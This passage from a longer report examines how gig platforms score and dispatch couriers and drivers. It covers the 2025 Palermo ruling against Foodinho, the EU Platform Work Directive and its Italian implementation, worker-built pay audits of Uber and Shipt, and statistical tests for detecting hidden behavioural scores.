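Both courts also rejected trade secrecy as a reason not to disclose. According to NIdiL CGIL, they held that a company can't rely on it when workers' fundamental rights, such as union freedom, are at stake. This is a generous reading of the law, which had just been amended to exempt secret systems, and a higher court might read the exemption more literally.

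### The Palermo judgment of December 2025

Foodinho challenged the Palermo order of June 2023, arguing that the fast procedure didn't cover riders, that the unions weren't representative enough, and that it had already given the required information. The court decided the challenge on 15 December 2025, nearly three years after the unions' first letter.

Judge Cinzia Soffientini rejected all three arguments. On the third, she found that Foodinho was still in breach because it had not told the unions how much weight each parameter carried in the couriers' score, how the parameters interacted, or whether any of them prevailed over the others. General or narrative descriptions were not enough, though Foodinho did not have to hand over the mathematical formula. The unions were entitled to these details because the score affected access to slots and work, and they could not do their job without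 understanding it. Soffientini also ordered Foodinho to publish the ruling on its courier recruitment page.

A company can truthfully tell couriers that it considers distance and reliability without telling them how much reliability matters. In the simple dispatch formula from earlier, a courier's record adds w × (1 − reliability) to the minutes to pickup, so a courier with a reliability of 0.80 has a handicap of 0.2 × w against one with a perfect 1.00. If w is 2, the handicap is 24 seconds, and the courier can mostly ignore it and wait near busy restaurants. If w is 50, the handicap is ten minutes, and the courier might go to work with a fever to protect their record.

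Interaction matters because the same inputs can affect couriers differently depending on how they are combined. If the company instead multiplied the pickup time by (2 − reliability), the same courier's times would go up by 20%, which adds 24 seconds to a two-minute pickup but three minutes to a 15-minute one. A poor record would then do the most harm to couriers who live far from the restaurants.

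An input can also override all the others if the software uses it as a cutoff. If the software ignores everyone with a reliability score below 0.75, a courier at 0.74 gets no jobs, even when standing outside the restaurant. The company could still truthfully say that reliability has only a small weight in the formula, because the software applies the formula only to couriers who meet the cutoff.

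Even a list of percentage weights can mislead. For example, a score might give deliveries a weight of 45% and customer ratings 33%, with each measured from 0 to 5. If every courier in a city gets between 4.8 and 5 for deliveries, that input can separate them by at most 0.09 points. If their customer ratings run from 1 to 5, ratings can separate them by 1.32 points and will largely decide the ranking, despite their lower weight. Foodinho stretched each input across the full scale, which reduced this problem but created another.

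NIdiL CGIL says the judgment requires disclosure of the "effective" weight of the parameters. It isn't clear whether Soffientini had statistical spread in mind, but a union could reasonably use the word to ask for the spread of each input as well as its percentage weight.

Glovo had introduced free log-in seven months before the ruling, so for riders working today the more useful part of the 2023 order is the duty to explain how Foodinho assigns deliveries.

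### Who the EU directive covers

The European Parliament and the Council adopted the Platform Work Directive, whose Italian text is *Direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2024), on 23 October 2024. It rests on the EU's powers over working conditions and over the protection of personal data. Because data protection law covers everyone, most of the chapter on algorithmic management, which means using software to direct and evaluate workers, applies to self-employed couriers even if a court would not call them employees. The duties on health and safety and on formal consultation protect only employees.

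Italy's draft implementing law, the Camera dei deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante recepimento della direttiva (UE) 2024/2831* (2026), follows the chapter closely and explicitly includes the self-employed. The government sent this draft to parliament in July 2026, and some wording may differ in the final decree.

The chapter covers systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers, including decisions about access to work assignments. This closes the gap that the 2023 amendment opened in Italy. A platform couldn't avoid the requirements by having a manager approve the weekly ranking, because the score would still support the manager's decision. The chapter would also cover booking priority and dispatch, the two places where a score is hardest to see.

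### Data that platforms may not use

Article 7 of the directive bans several uses of personal data. In the Italian draft, a platform may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations. It may not collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work, or use data to infer traits such as ethnic origin, religion, disability, health or union membership. It also may not identify people by comparing their biometric data with other people's in a database.

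The ban on off-duty collection would cover the kind of tracking inspectors found in Glovo's app. The ban on inferring traits is much less effective against proxies, because software can track who works on Friday evenings without inferring anyone's religion.

The law is less clear on strikes. The directive bans using personal data to *predict* whether people will exercise fundamental rights such as collective action. Foodinho's penalty for strikers might fall outside the ban, because it is based on a count of no-shows rather than a prediction. The Italian draft instead bans processing data that *affect* the exercise of those rights, and a court could well apply that to a score that makes strikers lose their booking priority.

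### What the directive requires platforms to reveal

Article 9 applies most directly to hidden scores. Platforms must disclose the categories of data and the main parameters that a system takes into account, the relative importance of those parameters, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences decisions. The Italian draft refers to the parameters' "impact" instead of their relative importance. Platforms must also disclose what they monitor, including customers' ratings. They must provide this information in a clear written document and give workers' representatives a complete and detailed version before the system goes into use.

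A company with the simple dispatch formula would therefore have to reveal that reliability affects offers and roughly how much. Sky TG24's *Direttiva Rider, dalla subordinazione all’algoritmo* (2026) gives the example of riders learning how much customer reviews affect their daily work. The directive in effect extends part of the Palermo court's answer to the whole EU, although it doesn't explicitly mention interaction or dominance.

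Some scores could still go undisclosed because the duty covers only "main" parameters. A company might leave out a tie-breaker like DiDi's service score as too minor, even if ties are common. Representatives would benefit from asking how often each parameter changes who gets the work.

A trained model such as DiDi's GenMatch has no explicit weight w to disclose. Its developers could still measure each factor's relative importance by rerunning past matches with altered records, but the directive doesn't require this test. A company could instead say only that past cancellations have "some influence".

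Disclosure also depends on the company understanding its own system. Foodinho's representatives could not at first explain a rating in the company's database, and a disclosure document written by the same people would probably have left it out.

### Checking the effects on workers

One of the two kinds of assessment the directive requires is a data protection impact assessment, for which platforms must seek the views of workers and their representatives. Under the Italian draft, platforms must give the representatives a copy, and workers can complain to the labour inspectorate if a platform doesn't carry out the assessment.

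Platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or, if necessary, stop using it. This requirement would have helped the unions in the Palermo discrimination case, where the judge found no legal basis for ordering the impact assessment they wanted.

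To evaluate whether a score treats disabled couriers equally, a company would ideally compare their scores with other couriers' scores, but it usually doesn't know who is disabled, and Article 7 forbids it to infer this. It could still test the scoring rule, for example by deleting one week of work from each of 1,000 couriers' records and checking how many lose their booking priority and how long they take to regain it. This would measure the damage from a week's illness without identifying anyone who had been ill. To find out how much more often disabled couriers miss a week, the company would need outside statistics or information that workers volunteered.

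### Human decisions and human review

Under Italy's final law, Legislative Decree 208/2026, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or take a decision that does equivalent harm, though algorithms may assist. NT+ Lavoro's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l’algoritmo* (2026) identifies this as the law's most incisive constraint. Sky TG24 reports that a purely automated deactivation is void, except for a block of up to 72 hours for security reasons such as preventing fraud. An automatic suspension for low customer ratings, which the Dutch regulator found at Uber, would not fit that exception.

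Whether losing slots or offers counts as equivalent harm is much less certain. Losing one Friday evening slot surely doesn't. But by Antonio Prisco's account, riders in Deliveroo's lowest booking group could sometimes reserve no hours at all. For a rider who normally works 40 hours, that is close to a suspension, and a court ought to consider the hours lost as well as whether the account is still open.

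Workers also have a right to an explanation of decisions that a system made or supported. They can ask the platform to review the more serious decisions, and it must reply within two weeks. These rights are far more useful for challenging an account closure than for challenging dispatch, because a courier can't ask for a review of a decision to withhold an offer they never knew about. Worker representatives who have the full list of parameters are better able to challenge dispatch than a courier acting alone.

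The directive gives platforms a reason to disclose as little as they can, because a company that admits to scoring couriers on weekend work may be supplying evidence that it is their employer. The directive presumes that people are employees when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them, and the Italian draft counts the use of automated systems among those facts. NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria* (2026) explains that the platform has to prove otherwise, although for contracts that began before 2 December the presumption applies only from that date.

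The penalties in Italy may not outweigh that incentive. Sky TG24 reports ordinary fines of €3,000 to €10,000, rising to €60,000 when a breach involves at least 50 workers and affects matters such as pay or dismissal. For a platform with 5,000 couriers, €60,000 is €12 per courier. The draft applies the GDPR's far higher fines to the banned uses of data, so a platform might face a much larger fine for inferring that a courier is ill than for hiding how heavily it penalises absences.

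### Where the directive stood after the deadline

Most couriers in the EU don't yet have these rights in national law. Only four member states met the deadline to implement the directive (Stawiska, 2026). Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive.

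Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three countries the day before the deadline, and Lithuania was not among them. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and that France's labour minister had said France would be late. Simits (2026), in *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*, reports that fourteen Greek delivery unions were still sending their demands to the labour ministry's drafting committee in October.

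The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and a courier generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Deliveroo and Uber workers in a country without a national law still have to rely on the GDPR and existing labour law. On 2 December, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can also take them to court. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for adopting a whistleblower directive late.

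Few governments have openly opposed the rules. According to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a personal commentary, none voted against the directive in October 2024, and only Germany abstained, because its coalition was divided. The abstention is weak evidence that Germany objected to disclosing scores, since the directive's most prominent part is the presumption of employment. Italy's 2023 amendment is better evidence of what governments dislike about disclosure, which is the paperwork it creates for employers. Italian unions still saw reluctance in 2026, when CGIL (2026) told parliament that an earlier decree-law on platform work, issued that April, fell short of the directive's information duties.

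Platforms have objected to disclosure mainly in court, and the directive rules out two of their objections. A company can no longer avoid the information duties by denying that it is an employer, because they also cover self-employed workers. It also can't refuse to inform representatives because it has already told each courier, since representatives have their own right to the information. Secrecy is the objection most likely to return, but a useful disclosure can be very short. A platform could state that a poor record adds at most five minutes to a courier's estimated pickup time, that the addition is the same for short and long trips, and that no record excludes a courier outright. Couriers would then know how much their record counts, whether its effect depends on trip length, and whether reliability outweighs other factors, while a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to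 build the software.

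## What pooled trip records show

Some drivers have pooled the records they can already get so that researchers can look for changes in pay and waiting times across many drivers at once.

The main audit of this kind for Uber is *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, by Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and colleagues at Oxford. It covers more than 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers between 2016 and 2024, and mainly compares the years before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, which began in London in February 2023. Uber used to keep a fixed percentage of each fare, but now varies the passenger's price and the driver's pay independently.

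### How access requests become an audit

Each driver first has to get their own data. In *Tutorial Workers of Uber Eats* (2025), PersonalData.IO advises couriers to open Uber's privacy form without logging in, identify themselves as a driver or courier, and paste in a prepared request. It then advises them to check that Uber's confirmation email includes their request, which would help them prove what they asked for if Uber sent too little data.

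According to Privacy International's *Managed by Bots*, Worker Info Exchange filed over 500 requests for workers' data with seven companies, including Uber, Deliveroo and Amazon Flex. For the Oxford audit, drivers signed an affidavit that let Worker Info Exchange request and receive their files on their behalf.

*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) applied the same method to people who review online content for outsourcing companies. The moderators obtained contracts and confidentiality agreements that the companies had withheld, but the companies also acknowledged holding extensive data that they didn't fully provide. An incomplete response like this can support a complaint to a regulator, though it isn't evidence of what the missing data contains.

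An Uber driver typically received 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of Uber's systems. Binns and colleagues had to work out what the columns meant, using Uber's guidance, drivers' weekly earnings reports and the drivers' own knowledge. They removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code before analysing the pooled data.

The files had no trip ID to link trips in one table with payments in another, so the researchers matched them by time. This is easy if a driver finishes one trip at 18:40 and the next at 19:15, but harder if two short trips end within minutes of each other. A few wrong matches would hardly affect average pay, but they could make Uber's share of a single fare look extremely high or low.

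A data field's meaning can also change while its name stays the same. Until February 2022, "original fare" was the price the passenger paid, and the payments file listed a matching commission of 20% or, later, 25%. Then the commission charges disappeared and the original fare no longer seemed to be the passenger's price, though it appeared to regain its old meaning in February 2023. Binns and colleagues noticed the change because they had checked the field with drivers, and they excluded that year from their analysis of Uber's share.

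A search for hidden scores would run the same risk. For example, the rating in Glovo's app reportedly became 4.5 for everyone in 2021. A researcher who pooled files from before and after that change might conclude that customers had suddenly started to treat every courier alike.

### Longer waits and lower hourly pay

Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay using two definitions of working time. Uber counts only the time a driver spends going to a pickup or carrying a passenger. A British employment tribunal, whose view the Supreme Court upheld, also counted time spent logged in and available for work. The figures below are adjusted for inflation, but not for fuel, insurance or other costs.

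| Time counted as work | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting, pickups and trips | £22.20 an hour | £19.06 an hour | −14% |
| Pickups and trips only | £37.01 an hour | £35.91 an hour | −3% |

Both rows show the same pay divided by different hours, so dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough share of the time drivers spent on jobs. That share fell from 60% to 53%. Most of the drop in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay during jobs. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for their next job than carrying passengers.

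A behavioural score that withholds offers from some Uber drivers is a poor explanation for a rise in the average wait. If the number of trips stays the same, a score mainly moves offers between drivers, so longer waits for some are offset by shorter waits for others. A larger workforce would make nearly everyone wait longer. Drivers who took part in the research suspected that the workforce had grown, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. A score could still have raised the average in this sample if the 258 drivers tended to have poor records, which is possible because drivers who have had problems with Uber may be more likely to request their data.

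Uber told the BBC that it didn't recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false" (*Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). It also said that the average percentage it keeps had been stable for several years. The audit's figures partly support this, since the mean stayed at 25%. But the median rose to 29%, and Uber tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares.

In the audit, Binns and colleagues also tested whether past patterns could predict pay. They trained models on over 60 pieces of information about each trip, such as its distance, duration and time of day. They measured accuracy by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023.

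The researchers interpret this collapse as a sign that drivers' knowledge of what trips pay had lost its value. Their own table gives some reason for caution, because a model trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 data scored 0.83 on 2024. These models should also have failed if dynamic pricing had simply broken the old pattern. The changed meaning of "original fare" in 2022 may have contributed to the collapse, if that field was among the inputs. In any case, the models predict what a trip pays once a driver has it, not which driver gets it.

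### The drivers who gained and the drivers who lost

A score that moves work between drivers would be easier to see by comparing them. Binns and colleagues had continuous monthly data on 114 drivers from February 2022 to February 2024. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after dynamic pricing began and 21 earned more. Average hourly pay for the whole group, including waiting time, fell from £18.52 to £17.07.

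The researchers say this drop is larger than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if these figures are not adjusted for inflation. If so, some of the 21 may also have been worse off in real terms.

Drivers whose pay held steady or rose and those whose pay fell had worked similar hours and had similar experience. The first group tended to have higher acceptance rates, and more of their trips paid them about 76% of the fare. Binns and colleagues consider both differences small and suggest that together they may explain part of the gap.

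The difference in acceptance rates is the closest the audit comes to evidence of a hidden score. It fits a common suspicion among drivers that Uber sends less work to people who refuse it. But refusing offers can lower hourly pay even if Uber doesn't penalise it. Suppose drivers get an offer after every ten minutes of waiting, and each trip takes 20 minutes and pays £10. A driver who accepts everything completes a trip every 30 minutes and earns £20 an hour. A driver who refuses half the offers waits 20 minutes on average, completes a trip every 40 minutes and earns £15 an hour.

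The same arithmetic could explain why the gap would grow when work becomes scarce. If each offer took five minutes to arrive, the two drivers would earn £24 and £20. Doubling that wait would cut the first driver's pay by 17% and the second's by 25%, although the software treats them identically. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because drivers who get better offers have less reason to refuse them.

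Drivers who joined after dynamic pricing began earned more per hour, which raised the overall average. This might be because Uber favours newcomers or because they work at busier times. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024), a study of ride-hailing in Chicago, reported some favouritism towards new drivers with a little experience, but also found that pay rose with working time. Neither study establishes that the software gave newcomers better trips because they were new.

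### Why unequal pay doesn't prove a score

In the report *The human price of dynamic pay* from Britain's Trades Union Congress, Tim Sharp cites the split between the 93 and the 21 and attributes unequal pay for the same work to "what appears to be personalised algorithmic decisions". Binns and colleagues make no such finding in their audit. They say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' own behaviour may have changed at the same time. They therefore can't attribute the changes to a single score within dynamic pricing either.

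Chance can also produce large differences in earnings. Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated a 40-hour week in a city where every driver behaved identically and each passenger got the nearest free car. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and approaches 1 if one person earns everything. With 15 taxis per square kilometre and little demand, the coefficient was 0.32. It fell to 0.01 when demand rose to 60% of the distance the taxis could drive.

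The drivers in the simulation had no ratings or records. A driver who happened to drop a passenger far from the next request earned less. The result also suggests that a surplus of drivers could cause both problems in the Oxford data, by lengthening waits and widening the differences in pay.

Luck is a weaker explanation for differences that last a year. Bokányi and Hannák acknowledge that in their model the gaps would eventually even out. Pay in the two Oxford groups differed for many months, though the gap narrowed somewhat towards the end of 2024. Sorting drivers by whether their pay fell creates part of that gap. But if luck explained all of it, the drivers whose pay fell would tend to have started with unusually high pay, and the two groups started at similar levels. Something more lasting probably separated them, such as where they worked, which trips they accepted or how Uber treated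 them.

The researchers could better separate lasting differences from luck by grouping drivers by their pay in the first six months and comparing the groups' pay in the next six. This wouldn't identify the cause of any lasting difference, but it would show which drivers' offers were worth examining to find it.

### What the files and Uber's own statements reveal

Before the drivers' first court rulings, the App Drivers & Couriers Union claimed that Uber kept secret profiles of drivers, with categories such as "late arrival/missed ETA" and "negative attitude" (Fortune, 2020). The drivers also wanted to see tags for qualities such as professionalism and navigation skills, and notes that Uber staff had attached to their profiles. The Amsterdam appeal court later ordered Uber to disclose profiles and tags of this kind.

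Access requests can in principle reveal hidden behavioural labels, because the data comes from the company's own systems. The published Oxford results don't identify any label that Uber used to choose between drivers. They include one behavioural measure, the acceptance rate, but don't show how much weight, if any, it had in dispatch.

Statements by Uber's executives provide more evidence about allocation than the files do. Binns and colleagues quote its chief executive telling investors in February 2024 that the company was focusing on "targeting of different trips to different drivers", based on drivers' preferences or "behavioral patterns". This is good evidence that Uber wanted to use individual behaviour in allocation, but it could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them rather than giving fewer trips to drivers who cancel.

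Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report 2025* (2025) describes matching in Europe much as the company's help page does, without mentioning past conduct. The system also considers whether a match would avoid empty driving and improve the driver's chance of another request after the trip.

Uber says that rejecting offers does not restrict future access to the platform. This doesn't rule out a behavioural score, because a driver could keep full access to the app and still be second in line whenever another driver is equally close. Uber also says that its fares are not personalised, explaining that they don't use personal characteristics such as gender or race, or details such as the type of phone, but it doesn't mention a driver's past refusals. Both statements would be much easier to test if Uber said whether a driver's record affects the order in which it makes offers.

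### Two audits that workers built themselves

Workers can also collect records without an access request. Shipt, an American grocery delivery company owned by Target, used to pay $5 per order plus 7.5% of the customer's bill. In 2020 it began moving workers to a new, unpublished formula. In *Bargaining With the Black-Box*, Calacci and Pentland (2022) describe the Shipt Calculator, a text-message service they built with worker organisers to check the change.

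Workers sent screenshots of their pay histories, and software read the amounts. It sometimes dropped a digit and turned a $16 order into a $6 one, which would have looked like a pay cut. The researchers therefore removed orders whose totals didn't add up, along with very large orders and workers who had sent fewer than ten. This left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. An earlier account from the labour group Coworker.org, *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, reports a similar main result based on 6,503 data points from 213 workers.

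Because the old formula was public, Calacci and Pentland could calculate what it would have paid for each order placed under the new one. A $50 order, for example, would have paid $8.75. On average, workers gained $0.57 per order, but about 41% of them earned less than before. Half of those workers lost at least 10%. The same workers tended to lose week after week, and the researchers found no link between the losses and the state they worked in.

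This is stronger evidence about pay than the Oxford comparison of two years, because changes in demand can't explain why the same order would have paid more under the old formula. But it reveals almost nothing about dispatch, because Shipt had published no rule for choosing workers that the researchers could apply to past orders, and the screenshots showed only completed orders. A worker who lost half their offers because of a score would have sent fewer screenshots, but each one could have looked normal.

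Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, first considered studying offers. Members of their partner union in Colorado thought Uber and other companies deliberately kept drivers from qualifying for bonuses. To check, drivers would have had to photograph each offer in the 15 to 30 seconds before it expired, often while driving. The group decided this was too much work and potentially dangerous, and measured the company's share of each fare instead.

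Drivers who use FairFare link their Uber accounts through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll data. The Colorado sample included 45 drivers and 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024, and Uber kept 30% of the fare on average. The drivers who answered a survey guessed that Uber kept 55%, but the actual figure for them was 33%. The researchers excluded rides on which Uber made a loss, which raises the average somewhat, while the Oxford audit included them.

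| | Uber, United Kingdom | Shipt, United States | Uber, Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 258 drivers, over 1.5 million trips | 140 workers, 5,271 orders | 45 drivers, 76,625 rides |
| Source | Files from access requests | Screenshots of pay histories | Linked driver accounts |
| Comparison | Before and after dynamic pricing | Each order against the old formula | Uber's share of each fare |
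| Main result | Real hourly pay down 14%, including waiting | About 41% of workers paid less | Uber kept 30% on average |
| Data on offers | Acceptance rates | None | None |

By late November 2024, over 500 drivers across the United States had contributed records of more than 800,000 rides to FairFare. A larger sample makes the pay figures more reliable, but it can't fill the last row of the table. Calacci and colleagues note that the companies still hold most of the data on how they assign rides.

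### The data that would test for a score

A decisive test would start from requests for work, because a driver's trip history leaves out the requests that went to someone else. For each request, researchers would need:

- every offer the company made, in order, with the time and the driver's response
- every nearby worker it could have chosen, including those it passed over, with their vehicle type and estimated pickup time
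- each worker's acceptance rate, cancellations, ratings, tier and internal scores, as logged just before the first offer
- the other requests in the same batch, and any filter that removed a worker before matching began

Researchers need each driver's acceptance rate at the time of each offer, because a refusal lowers it. If they used the rate from the end of the day, drivers who had received and refused many offers would have low rates, and the company might seem to favour drivers with low rates. Researchers also need the other requests in the same batch, or they could mistake ordinary batch matching for a penalty.

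An access request can't supply the full log, because the positions and scores of nearby drivers are other people's data. A regulator could inspect it, or a court could order the company to give an independent expert a version without names.

### A regression and a matched comparison

With that log, researchers could estimate how much each factor affects the choice of worker. A suitable method is a conditional logit, which compares the workers who were available for the same request. It gives worker i a weight:

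weight of i = exp(−a × minutes to pickup + b × score + other factors)

The chance that worker i gets the first offer is this weight divided by the sum of all available workers' weights. The researchers estimate a and b from the data. If b is zero, the score made no difference once they had accounted for distance and the other factors.

The ratio b/a converts the score into minutes. If a is 0.5 and b is 4, a full point of reliability counts as much as eight minutes of pickup time, the same as setting w = 8 in the simple dispatch formula. This estimate would let a court or union check a company's claim that records have only a small influence.

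Distance may not have a constant effect, and the same drivers will appear in the data thousands of times. *Effect of trip attributes on ridehailing driver trip request acceptance* (2024), a study of how drivers respond to offers, dealt with these problems by using curves where straight lines fitted badly and by adjusting for each driver's general tendency to accept. After the adjustment for that tendency, drivers' social and demographic characteristics no longer had a significant effect. A test of dispatch would need the same precautions, although it would model the company's choice instead of the driver's.

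Researchers should also be careful about what they hold constant. If the software predicts whether a driver will accept a trip and ranks drivers by that prediction, a poor record may reduce a driver's work by lowering the prediction. Comparing only drivers with the same predicted acceptance would hide this effect, and the estimate of b could be zero even though drivers had received less work because of their refusals.

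A matched comparison is easier to explain to a court. For each request, researchers would look for two available drivers with the same type of vehicle and pickup times within 30 seconds of each other, but clearly different scores. They would keep the pairs in which one driver got the offer. If the score played no part and the drivers were otherwise alike, the higher-scoring driver should get the offer about half the time. In 1,000 independent pairs, that would usually mean between 469 and 531 offers, so 600 would be strong evidence that the score, or something closely linked to it, affected the choice. The range would be wider if a few drivers appeared in many of the pairs.

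Published cutoffs allow a simpler test that needs no data on nearby drivers. Where a tier requires 75% acceptance, researchers could compare the offers per hour that drivers at 74% and 76% received. The two groups should otherwise be similar, so a sharp jump at the cutoff would suggest that the tier affects offers. However, some drivers work hard to stay just above the cutoff, and researchers would have to check that those drivers don't also choose busier hours.

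Uber could get the clearest answer by experiment. It says it already uses A/B testing, which means trying different versions of a feature and measuring the results. It could leave drivers' records out of matching in randomly chosen hours and see which drivers get more offers and which get fewer. Randomising by hour would work better than randomising by driver, because drivers compete for the same requests and a change for one affects the others.

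Workers would struggle to run these tests with pooled files alone. The Oxford sample included 258 of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. If those 258 were spread at random, the chance that a given pair of neighbouring drivers were both in the sample would be about one in 150,000.

An airport would be a better place to start, because many drivers wait there for the same passengers, often in a queue that is supposed to run in order of arrival. If most drivers in the queue took part, they could record when they joined, their acceptance rates and when each offer came. Researchers could then check whether drivers with higher acceptance rates repeatedly got offers ahead of drivers who had arrived earlier with the same type of car. Parked drivers could also screenshot their offers safely, which the Colorado drivers couldn't do on the road.

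## What workers report in interviews and surveys

Trip records usually leave out the offers a worker refused or never received. Workers remember their refusals, though, and can describe what seemed to happen next. They can also explain how they change the way they work when they think an app is scoring them, whether or not it is.

### Orders and newcomers in Delhi and Bengaluru

*The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026) is a study of ride-hailing, delivery and home services in India. The two researchers interviewed 16 workers in the Delhi region and Bengaluru, mostly in person, and spoke by video to 21 platform executives, business leaders and worker advocates. One of the researchers used to work for an Indian platform.

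Some of the workers said the app gave more work and higher payouts to people who worked longer hours. The study also includes claims that orders slow down as a worker approaches a bonus, and that newcomers get more orders and better pay than experienced workers. These two claims came from the interviews with executives, business leaders and advocates, and were at least partly second-hand. The person who mentioned newcomers, for example, was passing on a complaint that workers often made.

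The workers' claim that the app favours long hours is hard to interpret without hourly figures. Someone who works 12 hours instead of 6 will get about twice as many orders even if hours worked have no effect on how the app allocates orders. The app favours long hours only if that person gets more orders per hour.

The evidence that newcomers have an advantage is somewhat better for pay than for orders. During fieldwork in Delhi, Kumar and Narayanan observed a strike by grocery couriers who said that their pay had fallen while new hires earned more for the same work. The company raised payouts and the strike ended. This suggests the dispute over pay was real, but a company can pay new couriers more per order without sending them more orders.

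Many of the workers believed that people made the decisions, and mentioned supervisors, store managers and "a team in Bangalore". One had never opened the parts of the app that reported acceptance rates and punctuality, so workers can be unaware of measures that the app shows them. The study lists acceptance rates, customer ratings, complaints and regular log-ins among the measures that feed into automated decisions, but it doesn't specify which company uses which measure or how much each one counts.

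### Why orders might slow near a bonus

American drivers report the same slowdown. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers protest Ubers black box fare system* describes a survey of more than 2,500 drivers in 45 states by PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, two groups that campaign for drivers. A third of the Uber drivers surveyed said they got offers more slowly as they neared the number of rides they needed for a bonus. Uber disputes the groups' claims.

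A company could have a financial reason to slow the offers. Suppose it earns ₹30 from each order and pays a ₹300 bonus for 20 orders in a day. An order sent to a courier who has completed 19 triggers the bonus, so dispatch software that maximises revenue minus bonus payments might send it to one who has completed five instead, even though nobody programmed it to do so. But this would also hurt the company, because couriers who learn that the last order never comes will stop chasing the bonuses meant to keep them working at busy times.

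Demand may also fall. Companies have little reason to pay a bonus for what couriers would do anyway, so couriers probably need most of a shift to reach the threshold. A courier who starts at noon might complete the 17th order at 9.30 pm, just as people stop ordering dinner.

Selective memory could produce the same impression. If waits average ten minutes and vary at random, about 8% will last more than 25 minutes. A courier who needs three more orders for a bonus then has a 23% chance of at least one such wait. With one bonus a week, this would happen about three times in 12 weeks. Long waits would be just as common earlier in the shift, but couriers have much less reason to remember those.

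| | Deliberate throttling | Falling demand | Selective memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| When waits get longer | Just before the threshold, at any hour | Late in the shift, whatever the order count | No more often near the threshold than at other times |
| Nearby couriers who are far from a bonus | Keep getting orders | Slow down too | Show no difference |
| After the courier earns the bonus | Waits get shorter again | Waits stay long | Waits don't change |

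Drivers could test these predictions with records they can already get. A driver's trip history shows the gaps between jobs, and saved bonus notices show how far the driver was from the threshold. Researchers could compare the last few gaps before a bonus with gaps at the same hour and on the same weekday when no bonus was available. This is much easier than testing for a hidden score, because it doesn't require data on every nearby driver. Researchers would have to allow for drivers who change their behaviour near a bonus, for instance by moving to a busier area.

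Falling demand and selective memory probably explain many of the reports, since both would occur even if bonuses had no effect on how the software assigned work. But the survey can't show that these factors explain every report, and the union members in Colorado who had the same suspicion were never able to test it.

### Reported penalties for refusing work

In the same survey, 73% of drivers who had declined low-fare rides said that Uber's app then offered them fewer rides or kept offering them only low-fare ones.

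The 73% figure combines two experiences, getting fewer offers after a refusal and getting more low fares, so it could include many drivers who noticed no drop in offers. Fewer offers could be a penalty, but more low fares might only mean that fares were low that day. Refusing a trip also lengthens the time between trips, even if the software treats everyone alike.

It would help to know how drivers who accepted every ride fared. As a rough comparison, 72% of drivers in the survey said it was harder to earn the same amount on Uber than a year earlier. *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates July 2025 Update* (2025), by the American labour-rights group NELP, cites that figure and reports that average weekly earnings fell between 2023 and 2024, from $531 to $513 at Uber and from $370 to $318 at Lyft. If nearly three quarters of drivers were finding it harder to earn, many who refused a ride would have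 had a poor week anyway.

Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) also concludes that platforms base how often they offer a worker jobs, and how profitable those jobs are, on the worker's compliance with measures such as customer ratings, acceptance and punctuality. Human Rights Watch interviewed 95 American platform workers between 2021 and 2023, 65 of them in Texas, and surveyed 127 workers in Texas. It studied Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Shipt, Favor and Amazon Flex.

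Published reward tiers partly confirm this conclusion for the companies that have them, but it is harder to check for the others. In 2022 Human Rights Watch asked all seven companies how ratings affected where, when and how people worked, and none supplied the requested data.

Of the 127 workers surveyed, 65 were "fearful" or "very fearful" of deactivation, and 40 had been deactivated at least once. Nearly half of those 40 said the platform eventually cleared them, which Human Rights Watch takes as a sign of a high error rate. The true error rate may be lower, because recruiters looked for respondents at restaurants, supermarkets and airports, where they were more likely to meet people who had got their accounts back than people who had lost them for good.

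Human Rights Watch acknowledges that its sample isn't representative. It found many of its interviewees through two workers' organisations, whose members may have had worse experiences than average. It kept only 127 of 476 survey responses after checking for fraud, eligibility and outliers. Those checks make the remaining answers more trustworthy, but they don't make the sample representative of workers in Texas.

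IBGE, Brazil's national statistics agency, asked about platform work in its regular household survey in 2024 and estimated that 1.7 million people did it as their main job. About three quarters of workers on delivery and ride-hailing apps said that the app determined which customers they served. This is good evidence of how widely apps control allocation, but it doesn't show whether the apps were ranking workers by their records, which most workers would be in no position to know.

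### Personalised pay and its link to allocation

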